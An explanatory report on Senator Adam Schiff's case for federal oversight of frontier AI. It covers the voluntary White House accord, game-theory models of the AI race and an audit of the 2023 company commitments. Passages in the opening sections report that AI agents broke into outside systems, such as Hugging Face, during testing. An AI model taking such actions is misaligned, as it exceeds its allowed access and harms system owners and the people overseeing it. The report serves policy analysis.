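# Senator Schiff's case against AI industry self-policing and for federal oversight

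## What Schiff said, and the voluntary accord he was answering

On 8 October 2026 US Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called for federal oversight of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and argued that the country cannot rely on the companies building it to police themselves. He was speaking at a technology summit held by Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress. His remarks were in large part a reply to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety statement that the leaders of six AI companies had signed with President Donald Trump at the White House on 29 September.

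Both the accord and Schiff's proposal concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the best-known ones. No federal statute sets safety rules for frontier models. A company that builds one decides which dangers to test for and how to respond to the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that companies also do much of the testing themselves. Under this system of self-policing, companies set their own safety rules, check their own compliance and decide what follows from a breach.

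The accord came at the end of a month in which a debate over whether to slow frontier AI dominated technology policy, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning of existential risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and OpenAI made a similar pledge and paused training of its most capable models. Companies meanwhile disclosed new cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had broken into outside systems during testing. Earlier in the month, Trump had called the safety warnings a "hoax". Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, one on the day of the accord.

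### The remarks of 8 October

Schiff said that "we need to put in place protocols and monitors" so that frontier models develop safely, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. He wanted federal officials to establish these safeguards rather than depend on what companies volunteer to do. He did not define "protocols" or "monitors," but a protocol is presumably a rule for how a developer tests and secures a model, and a monitor is a person or body that checks whether the developer follows it.

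Schiff was blunter about the president's case for the accord, saying, "I certainly don't believe the self-policing moral authority argument is sufficient." The phrase "self-policing moral authority" combines Trump's praise of the companies for "self-policing" with his description of the accord as "morally binding".

His two reasons were that there was "just too much profit motive" and too much of a collective action problem, which the whole industry faces globally. MeriTalk also reports that he called voluntary self-regulation "difficult to sustain", but that phrase is part of the outlet's paraphrase, so it is a less certain record of his words than the full sentences it quotes.

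Whatever its rivals do, a company has a profit motive to build more capable models and to avoid safety measures that delay them. Even a company with excellent intentions would also face a collective action problem, in which all would gain from restraint but each gains by not restraining itself. Schiff said that companies and countries are both under pressure to build powerful systems faster than their competitors, so whoever puts safety first risks falling behind.

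A federal statute can bind every developer in the United States, which would relieve an American company of the fear that its American rivals will cut corners, but it cannot bind a developer in China. Schiff used the word "globally" to describe the race, and he also wanted oversight that would neither stifle innovation nor weaken the country's ability to compete with China. MeriTalk's report does not explain how federal rules would deal with competition from developers outside the United States.

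The dangers he named were catastrophic misuse, attacks on the financial system and threats to personal privacy. The list omits AI agents that escape their developers' control, although such agents had been widely reported in September and Schiff had written about "rogue" agents less than a month before. MeriTalk gives the three dangers as examples, so the omission may mean little, but it leaves some doubt about whether his monitors would mainly look for people misusing a model or for the model itself misbehaving inside the company.

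### What the six companies signed

The one-page accord is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It carries the names of Trump, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk. Reports in September gave Musk's company as xAI, while the White House in December gave it as SpaceX. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* explained that xAI is now part of SpaceX.

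Several executives attended the meeting but did not sign the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon both build AI models, so the accord would not cover some large American developers even if every signatory honoured it fully.

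The accord concerns the frontier models that companies are training and selling now, although the "superintelligence" in its title ordinarily means AI far beyond human ability. The accord follows the usage in an executive order of the same day, which told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows.

The signatories set out four "layers of controls and audits", and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) printed most of the wording:

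- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended (their "alignment"), both in training and after release. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats get particular attention. The controls should also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** Staff with the authority to do so check that the controls, the monitoring and the detection of problems work, and see that the company fixes what does not.
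- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the whole arrangement, take reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company remedies any faults.

The clause on hacking follows recent incidents that Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) recounts. In July, OpenAI revealed that during internal tests its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Anthropic, Google and Meta later disclosed incidents of their own.

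Under the accord, an outside auditor joins each company's own staff in checking compliance, but the companies otherwise still police themselves. They write the rules, both individually and together in the accord's regular meetings on standards, and they decide what happens after a breach, since the process ends with the board committee. Each company also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard pointed out that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Six auditors could therefore apply six different standards to six different sets of controls, leaving readers no way to compare their conclusions.

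### "Morally binding"

When a reporter asked whether the agreement was binding in any way, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding," and likened it to a constitution. Legally, the agreement is neither a contract with the government nor a regulation, and it lacks even the force of an executive order.

Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, examined the accord's wording in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by the council. Martin previously worked at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks and negotiates binding conditions with the companies involved. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the article's opening part, which Homeland Security News Wire reposted, Martin applied the same test to the accord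 and found that it left others to create all four qualities.

Martin's main complaint is about the words "believe" and "should" in the accord's central sentence, where the signatories say they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Nothing a company does can prove that statement false, even if it never hires an auditor. Martin wrote that a government lawyer would replace both words with "will" or "shall". By his reading, "will" appears only near the end, where the companies commit to meeting regularly on standards and best practices.

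The accord does contain a promise in the ordinary sense. It states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it, and Zuckerberg read this as a promise when he posted that the laboratories' leaders "have committed" to the controls and audits. The bigger problem is what they promised. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, observed in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" and offers no way to measure them. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made the related point that each firm may define safety on its own terms and that a breach has no consequences.

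The accord specifies no penalty or enforcer and does not require anyone to publish anything. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, so the government and the public would not necessarily learn if an auditor concluded that a company's controls had failed. Trump said at the White House that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", but he did not name them or say what they could do.

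One existing law might still give the promises some force. Aalok Mehta, who directs AI projects at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and used to lead responsible-AI policy at Google, explained how in an NPR interview, WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has authority over unfair and deceptive trade practices. A company that makes a public commitment signals that it intends to keep it, he argued, so the commission can treat the commitment as a deception if the company fails to follow through. Mehta called this the main enforcement mechanism he knew of.

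The theory is a serious one, since the commission has used it for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. How far it could help enforce the accord again depends on the wording. Under the commission's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A false claim to have hired an auditor could qualify. An opinion about what companies should do almost certainly could not, and a claim to have "robust" controls falls somewhere between, because the company itself decides what counts as robust.

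Enforcement is also limited because the commission chooses which cases to bring and acts after the fact. A first finding of deception generally leads to an order, and the company is fined only if it violates that order. The offence would be the misleading statement, so a company that openly left the accord would have deceived nobody, however dangerous its models were. Schiff instead wants a duty that a company cannot drop by announcing that it has changed its mind.

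### A first step, with dates

Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, called the accord "a start". Amodei, another signatory, said on the day that the technology "has very real risks" and that the mechanism for dealing with them was still under discussion. The accord's text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations.

Mehta gave two reasons to expect companies to comply voluntarily. First, they want people in America and abroad to use their products, and polls show that the public distrusts AI, so a reputation for safety has commercial value. Second, many of their employees are sincerely worried, partly because they work with models more advanced than any the public has seen. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said in the AP report that the freedom the accord leaves companies benefits safety research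 as well as the race to build more capable AI.

These are reasonable points, and the first bears directly on Schiff's argument because it means the profit motive can encourage safety as well as discourage it. But the profit motive encourages safety only to the extent that customers can tell a safe company from an unsafe one, and an accord that lets only company boards see audit results does little to help them do that.

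The Biden administration had also made the first-step argument. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described the voluntary commitments the administration obtained from AI companies that year as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Congress had not enacted those obligations by the time the next president convened another signing. According to Mehta, legislation was not expected in the near future this time either. AP also reported that the signatories were already taking some of the listed measures or had promised them earlier.

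The accord is also weaker than what some of its signatories had just asked for. In a mid-September essay, Amodei wrote that the most effective course was to regulate all frontier AI companies based in the United States, with mandatory transparency, third-party audits and outside evaluators permanently placed within the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and committed to such evaluators, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", as Nautilus reported. Two weeks later, the same three companies signed a one-page accord with no legal requirements. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, noted that the idea of pacing the development of new models had been dropped.

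The accord has since become somewhat firmer. On 3 December the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies and agreed dates with them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reported the dates, which the table shows alongside the layers of the September text.

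| Layer in the accord | Step agreed on 3 December | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to hold a meeting that reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

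This is the best evidence so far that the accord was a beginning. A company either hires an auditor by December 31 or it doesn't, so the commitment is more definite than a belief that companies should have auditors. It also gives the Federal Trade Commission a clearer promise to hold a company to, if it ever wants to. The government has also taken on a small role, calling the meetings and announcing the dates.

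The steps remain voluntary, however, and they concern how oversight is set up more than its results. Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies set their own internal minimum standards. The board committees are the last layer of oversight and the one that can order a remedy, but the companies promised only to aim for a meeting. By February 2027, outsiders may well know whether all six companies have auditors but not what any auditor found.

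### Schiff's position over the year

Schiff took this position well before the accord existed. At another Punchbowl event, on 11 March 2026, he discussed preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. He said Congress had "proved utterly incapable of regulating tech", citing social media and Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. He argued that Congress should therefore not take away the basic protections that states want to adopt. "Before we tell the states back off, we have to show we're capable," he said, according to the transcript in *At Punchbowl News Conference, Sen. Schiff Talks Iran War* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

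On the same occasion he defended Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration over limits on the military use of its models. He admired the company for standing up to the president and wished more businesses would join it. He thinks some AI companies mean well but that good intentions are not enough, so his distrust of self-policing does not come from hostility to the whole industry.

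His fullest statement came on 13 September, sixteen days before the signing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that "unenforceable voluntary commitments and self-regulation will not cut it", and presented this as a view he had expressed before. The post describes independent monitors who would work inside the AI companies, evaluate and report the risks, and ensure transparency, an idea he shortened to "monitors" in October. He called it one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and he wanted a statute to impose it on every company because a voluntary scheme reaches only those that agree to join.

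Schiff said regulation should not entrench monopolies, bypass important state laws, or contain broad exemptions that would shut out competition for decades. He also said the country must not cede ground to China. He wanted Congress to deal with AI's effects on jobs, taxes and energy costs, which go far beyond the safety of frontier models.

According to Virasoro Virtual's *Schiff pide regular la IA y advierte por la corrupción*, a Spanish-language summary, Schiff said in an early October interview, after the signing, that the firms behind the accord admit in private that they need clear rules. He said that in front of the president, whom he described as vindictive, they say what the president wants to hear.

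The public record supports half of this. The companies' wish for rules was no secret. Amodei had called for regulation in a public essay, and in his September post Schiff welcomed the fact that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". It is harder to establish why they then signed something so much weaker. They may have feared Trump. They may also have signed because a voluntary accord is easy to sign and does not stop a company from asking for a law as well. The second explanation does not assume bad faith, and it fits the accord's line about future legislation.

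Schiff's other AI work in 2026 includes a bill with Senator Curtis that would make companies disclose the copyrighted material they train on. Axios (2026) reported in March that he was also planning limits on AI in warfare and surveillance. *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (Charles, 2026) covers his appeal to Congress to refuse AI companies any bailout.

### What he left open

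Neither the October remarks nor the September post sets out a design for a regulator. Schiff spoke of federal officials without naming an agency, and several could claim the task. A consumer protection agency would look at what companies tell the public, while one with security duties would look first at weapons and cyberattacks and keep more of its findings secret.

Schiff did not say which models the rules would cover. His post says "all companies", but that cannot mean every firm that trains a model of any size, or the burden would fall hardest on the small competitors he wants to protect. The rules need a threshold, whether by computing power, by revenue or by what a model can do. Any threshold exempts those below it, and Schiff has warned against broad exemptions.

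The monitors' powers are just as unclear. In the post, they evaluate and report. But Schiff also wanted the law to ensure that companies "properly and safely pace new developments", which implies that someone could slow a company down. That could be the monitor, the agency that receives the monitor's report, or a court. If monitors can only report, they resemble the accord's external auditor, with the important difference that their reports would go outside the company. Giving them the power to halt a training run would be new in American software regulation.

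Schiff did not mention penalties, a curious gap in a case that rests on the word "unenforceable". A legal duty to admit monitors would be only a modest improvement on the accord if there were no penalty for turning them away.

Schiff has given a reason for Congress to settle such details itself rather than leave them to an agency. In the October interview he noted that the Supreme Court had overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and Schiff warned that lawsuits could tie up any new AI regulation. If Congress told an agency to monitor "frontier models" without defining the term, a company just above the agency's chosen threshold could ask a court to reject it, and each such challenge could delay monitoring further.

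## The economic argument that competition defeats voluntary restraint

The collective action problem, which Schiff gave as a reason for distrusting self-policing, is a standard idea in economics. Some AI executives describe their own position in these terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh took this exchange as their starting point in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and asked why coordination is so hard.

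### Careful or fast

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates the difficulty. Two companies each choose either to be careful, which takes time, or to be fast. The table gives one company's payoff, and the rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company is fast | 4 | 1 |

Against a careful rival, the company earns 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it earns 1 by being fast and 0 by being careful. Being fast earns 1 more either way, so the company does not need to guess what its rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could each have had 3 if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful does not change these payoffs, so a company that signs one still has the same reason to be fast.

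A penalty changes the payoffs. Suppose a regulator catches a fast company with probability p and fines it F. The company still gains 1 from speed but pays an average of pF in fines, so care becomes each company's best choice once pF exceeds 1. A fine of 2 is enough if the regulator catches more than half of all offenders, and a fine of 10 is enough if it catches more than a tenth. Monitoring without a penalty would not change the best choice in this version of the game, so Schiff's silence about penalties matters.

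The best theoretical case for a voluntary accord is that companies can also discipline each other if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each company stays careful until the other is fast, and is then fast in every later round. Let d be the weight a company puts on the next round relative to the present one. Staying careful brings 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − d) in total. Cheating brings 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + d/(1 − d) in total. Care is at least as good when d is one third or more, a condition that a company expecting to be in business for years can easily meet.

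The calculation assumes, however, that each company sees immediately when the other cheats. If cheating stays hidden for two rounds, the cheater collects 4 twice, and the condition becomes d² ≥ 1/3, so d must be at least about 0.58. If it stays hidden for six rounds, d must be at least about 0.83. A company can train a model and use it internally for months before outsiders learn what it can do, so a monitor who reports promptly would make even a voluntary arrangement more stable.

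Retaliation is also possible only if the companies continue to compete. If the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system would win the market for good, its rivals could not punish it afterwards.

### Races that somebody wins

Formal models of AI races often focus on that winner-takes-all case. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early example, models a race between n teams. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so e measures how much it minds losing to a rival.

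If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that probability by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), as long as that is below 1, and the chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). This chance rises with n because a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about its own AI's safety.

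Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows only its own capability or knows every team's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 1, which means a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all precautions.

| How much teams mind losing (e) | Number of teams | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if each knows all |
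|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

At either value of e, five teams are more dangerous than two, whatever the teams know. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks.

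Information raises the risk in all four rows. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result, finding that companies compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close.

The repeated game, in which monitoring helps, describes frontier companies better than *Racing to the Precipice* does, at least until one company is close to a decisive lead. Frontier companies release models every few months and respond to what their rivals do, while the teams in the paper choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. The paper's result is therefore weaker evidence against monitoring than it first appears.

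Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield also treated AI safety as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Without using a formal model, they argued that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety. They also looked for conditions that make cooperation easier, such as greater trust and a smaller advantage from being first.

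### How much a common rule might change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

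The same reasoning explains how an executive can sincerely ask for regulation while racing competitors. A rule that binds every company removes the pressure to match less careful rivals, so a company may want the rule out of self-interest. This fits the behaviour of the accord's signatories who had called for regulation two weeks earlier.

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) quantifies the gap between racing and a common rule with illustrative numbers. In its scenario, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable.

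The result depends on how much safety a company demands in return for one more month of delay. Under a common rule, delay costs only the interest on postponed profits, 0.25 percent a month, so the companies accept any month that lowers the accumulated danger by at least that much. A racing company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 percent. Its fear of losing the market adds another 7.5 percentage points. It therefore rejects a month's delay unless the delay provides about 33 times as much safety as a common rule would require.

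With these inputs, racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals slow down only partly and the chance falls to 57 percent.

Gan applied the model to the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed. If the accord's audits led every company to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, even though the companies would respond by racing harder. That is a real improvement, but a common rule on speed would reduce the risk far more. Making the accord's four layers compulsory would still leave each company free to choose its speed. So would Schiff's monitors, unless the law also gave someone the power to slow a company down.

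### Whether fear of ruin is enough

Trump said on the day of the accord that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", AP reported. The economic argument for this is that a company has so much to lose from a disaster that it will be careful even without a law.

Adding ruin to the two-company game shows where this works. Suppose that each fast company creates a probability q of a disaster that reduces both payoffs to 0. Against a careful rival, speed now earns 4(1 − q), which is less than 3 once q exceeds 25 percent. Fear of ruin then keeps two careful companies careful. Against a fast rival, though, the careful company earns 0 with or without a disaster, so speed remains the better choice at any q below 1. Two companies that start out fast will stay fast. (If a careful company could still earn something behind a fast rival, a high enough risk would make it careful too.)

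The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the usual label for the race, and it is right to do so when the risk is this high. A company then prefers to be careful as long as its rival is, so it needs assurance that the rival will be.

Trump's argument gets its best formal support from Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two companies advance at a speed of up to 1 while safety knowledge advances at a slower speed, g. Disaster becomes possible when the leading model gets ahead of safety. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. What the companies do depends on h, a single figure for the danger of racing:

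- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth when both race, they cannot sustain restraint.
- If h is between that figure and (1 − g)α, the extra growth a company gets from its own speed, both restraint and racing can sustain themselves.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, restraint can sustain itself and unconditional racing cannot.

In this model, a great enough fear of ruin keeps companies careful without government involvement. In the middle range, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example from that range, a leader that slows down while its rival is determined to race earns only about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing, but that is enough to make it race.

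Voluntary restraint also requires companies to believe that the danger is high, and they count only their own lost profits. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the case most favourable to Trump, in which a careless company alone suffers the harm it causes. Much of the harm from a frontier model's failure would fall on other people, and a company can lose no more than it owns. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical competitors who would both suffer the catastrophe. In that model, a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which they deploy a system that leaves society worse off, rather than deterring them from racing.

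Distrust makes matters worse. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models companies that each suspect their rival will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first do harm, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

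*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human players, supports the same conclusion. Players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their willingness to take risks did not alone explain their choices. Volunteers in a game do not have boards and lawyers as executives do, but the finding suggests that restraint is most fragile in companies that are behind. The accord depends on those companies as much as on the leaders.

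### Customers and insurers

A company may also be careful because carelessness is bad for business. Zuckerberg said the accord was meant to assure customers that AI "works in the way that we intend", according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). The day before the signing, OpenAI cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model because it had failed the company's own safety standards. OpenAI may have feared damage to its reputation, or something worse. Either way, the decision does not fit the crude game, in which no company slows down while its rivals press on.

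*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models reputation as the chance that the public finds out a team is unsafe and stops buying its product. To apply this to the two-company game, let p be the chance of exposure, and suppose that an exposed company earns nothing while an unexposed rival takes the whole market, worth 4. Against a careful rival, a fast company earns 4(1 − p), so care is better once p exceeds one quarter. Against a fast rival, a careful company earns 4p and a fast one earns (1 − p)(1 + 3p), so care is better once p exceeds one third. Above one third, care is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does.

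Reputation is a better safeguard than fear of ruin, because a careful company gains when its rival is caught being careless. But this works only if outsiders find out, and the accord lets companies keep audit results private. Customers also care most about harm to themselves, so a bank that buys a reliable coding model has no commercial reason to switch just because the model might help a stranger make a pathogen.

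Sellers bear some safety costs directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) lets those costs vary with how much customers use a model, which can give its provider and the firms that build on it a reason to invest in safety. Insurers could also encourage safety by charging careless companies more, but they would need access to the companies' internal information, much as a regulator would. They also cannot price a catastrophe with no precedent or pay for one larger than their capital. Customers and insurers are therefore likely to reward protection against common, visible failures, but much less likely to reward protection against the rare ones that Schiff wants the law to prevent.

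### Private agreements and the threat of a law

Companies might try to write their own enforceable contract, with penalties for going too fast. Antitrust law is an obstacle, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may be restraining trade. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote in *Slippery slop* that Amodei wanted the government to exempt companies so they could coordinate a slowdown. Khan opposed the idea. Schiff is co-leading a narrower bill with Senator Jim Banks, a Republican. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the bill would protect companies that share information about threats and coordinate their defences, while keeping the existing bans on price-fixing and monopolisation.

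Even without a contract, companies may behave well to keep Congress from acting. In the game, the threat of a law works if being fast raises the probability of a law by x, the law would cost the company L, and xL exceeds 1. But a law would apply to careful and careless companies alike, so a company that provokes one bears only part of the cost, and the threat is subject to the same collective action problem. It works best in an industry of a few large companies, any of which could bring on regulation by itself, and frontier AI is close to that.

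The threat also has to remain credible. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praised the accord partly because it might calm the concerns behind calls for more regulation. If the accord does calm them, it will weaken one of the pressures on companies to honour it. Khan saw this pattern in Meta's self-governance initiatives from about 2018, which in her view seemed intended more to forestall government scrutiny than to oversee the company.

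### A national law in a global race

A federal law would leave companies in China free to be fast, and Schiff calls the problem global. If a foreign rival stays fast, a careful American company gets 0 in the game whether it is careful by choice or by law. Solving the problem Schiff describes would therefore take more than the federal oversight he proposes.

The objection also applies to the accord, which binds no foreign company, so it favours self-policing only if the companies will not actually restrain themselves. It is weaker against rules that need not slow a company much, such as requirements to admit monitors or secure a model against theft, than against a requirement to pause.

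How much a pause would weaken the leader's position depends on the size of its lead and on how quickly ideas spread. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its early progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower loses that source and needs 12 months to catch up, or only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. A short American pause might therefore preserve the lead, but a long one would not. Cutting the flow of ideas to the follower lengthens the time available, so security rules could make restraint less risky.

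Gan also found that some domestic rules can backfire. A monthly cap on risk makes the leading country's companies safer but raises global risk in this scenario, because it slows them late in the race, when AI systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period avoid this problem.

A mutual pause would solve the problem that a national law cannot, if each country can detect cheating in time to respond. Timely detection becomes harder as computing power grows, because a country that breaks the pause can advance faster. In Gan's example, the agreement holds for almost 19 months. If the cost of monitoring is halved, it holds for almost 32 months, and if the cost doubles, it never holds. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China start by exchanging information about their data centres and the capabilities of their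 internal models.

Federal monitors would help here, because a government must be able to inspect its own companies before it can show another government that they have stopped. Schiff can therefore defend a national law as a step towards an international agreement, but not as a substitute for one.

### How far the models can be trusted

The numbers in these models are mostly assumptions. Gan took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that companies would race at an assumed speed. The model therefore does not prove that they race. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, a common rule cuts the danger by 21 percentage points rather than 69. Below about 12 percent, no strength of competition produces the assumed race.

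The models also differ on whether one company's restraint leads its rivals to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that it will if the company can make a credible commitment. In Gan's model, a small step by one company has no immediate effect on its rivals, and a large one makes them slow down only partly. An essay in Time objected more broadly that real competitors can talk, observe each other's commitments and lobby for rules, so they need not accept the terms on which they compete.

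Theory can establish that companies may race even when they all prefer restraint. They are more likely to do so when they cannot see each other's progress, when the prize for being first is large and when they think the danger is small. Whether those conditions hold in frontier AI is a question of fact, and so is the quality of the regulator. Gan's common rule binds every company perfectly and at no cost, and the regulator in the two-company game recognizes any violation it sees. A real agency could miss violations or measure the wrong thing, so these models cannot show that it would do better than the companies.

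## Studies of whether AI companies keep their safety promises

The closest precedent for the accord is a set of eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023, long enough ago to check whether the companies kept them. Apple joined in July 2024. Every signatory of the accord except xAI was among these 16 companies. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

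### The commitments of 2023

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

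The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Meta scored 67 percent and Nvidia 50. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
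| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find flaws ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

The companies' highest score, for marking AI-generated audio and images, overstates their performance because half of them made no audio or image models and automatically received most of the credit. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent, which is still the highest score for any commitment. Every company reported what its models could do, but these reports also serve as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to give the government unpublished information.

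Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give two average scores for this commitment, 17 and 23 percent. The averages differ because they list Palantir among the companies with no points in their text but give it full marks in their table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

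A zero for protecting model weights means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of protection. The company may still have protected its weights, and may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so an average of 53 percent does not mean that companies broke nearly half their promises. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for those scores, because a reward works only if people know about it.

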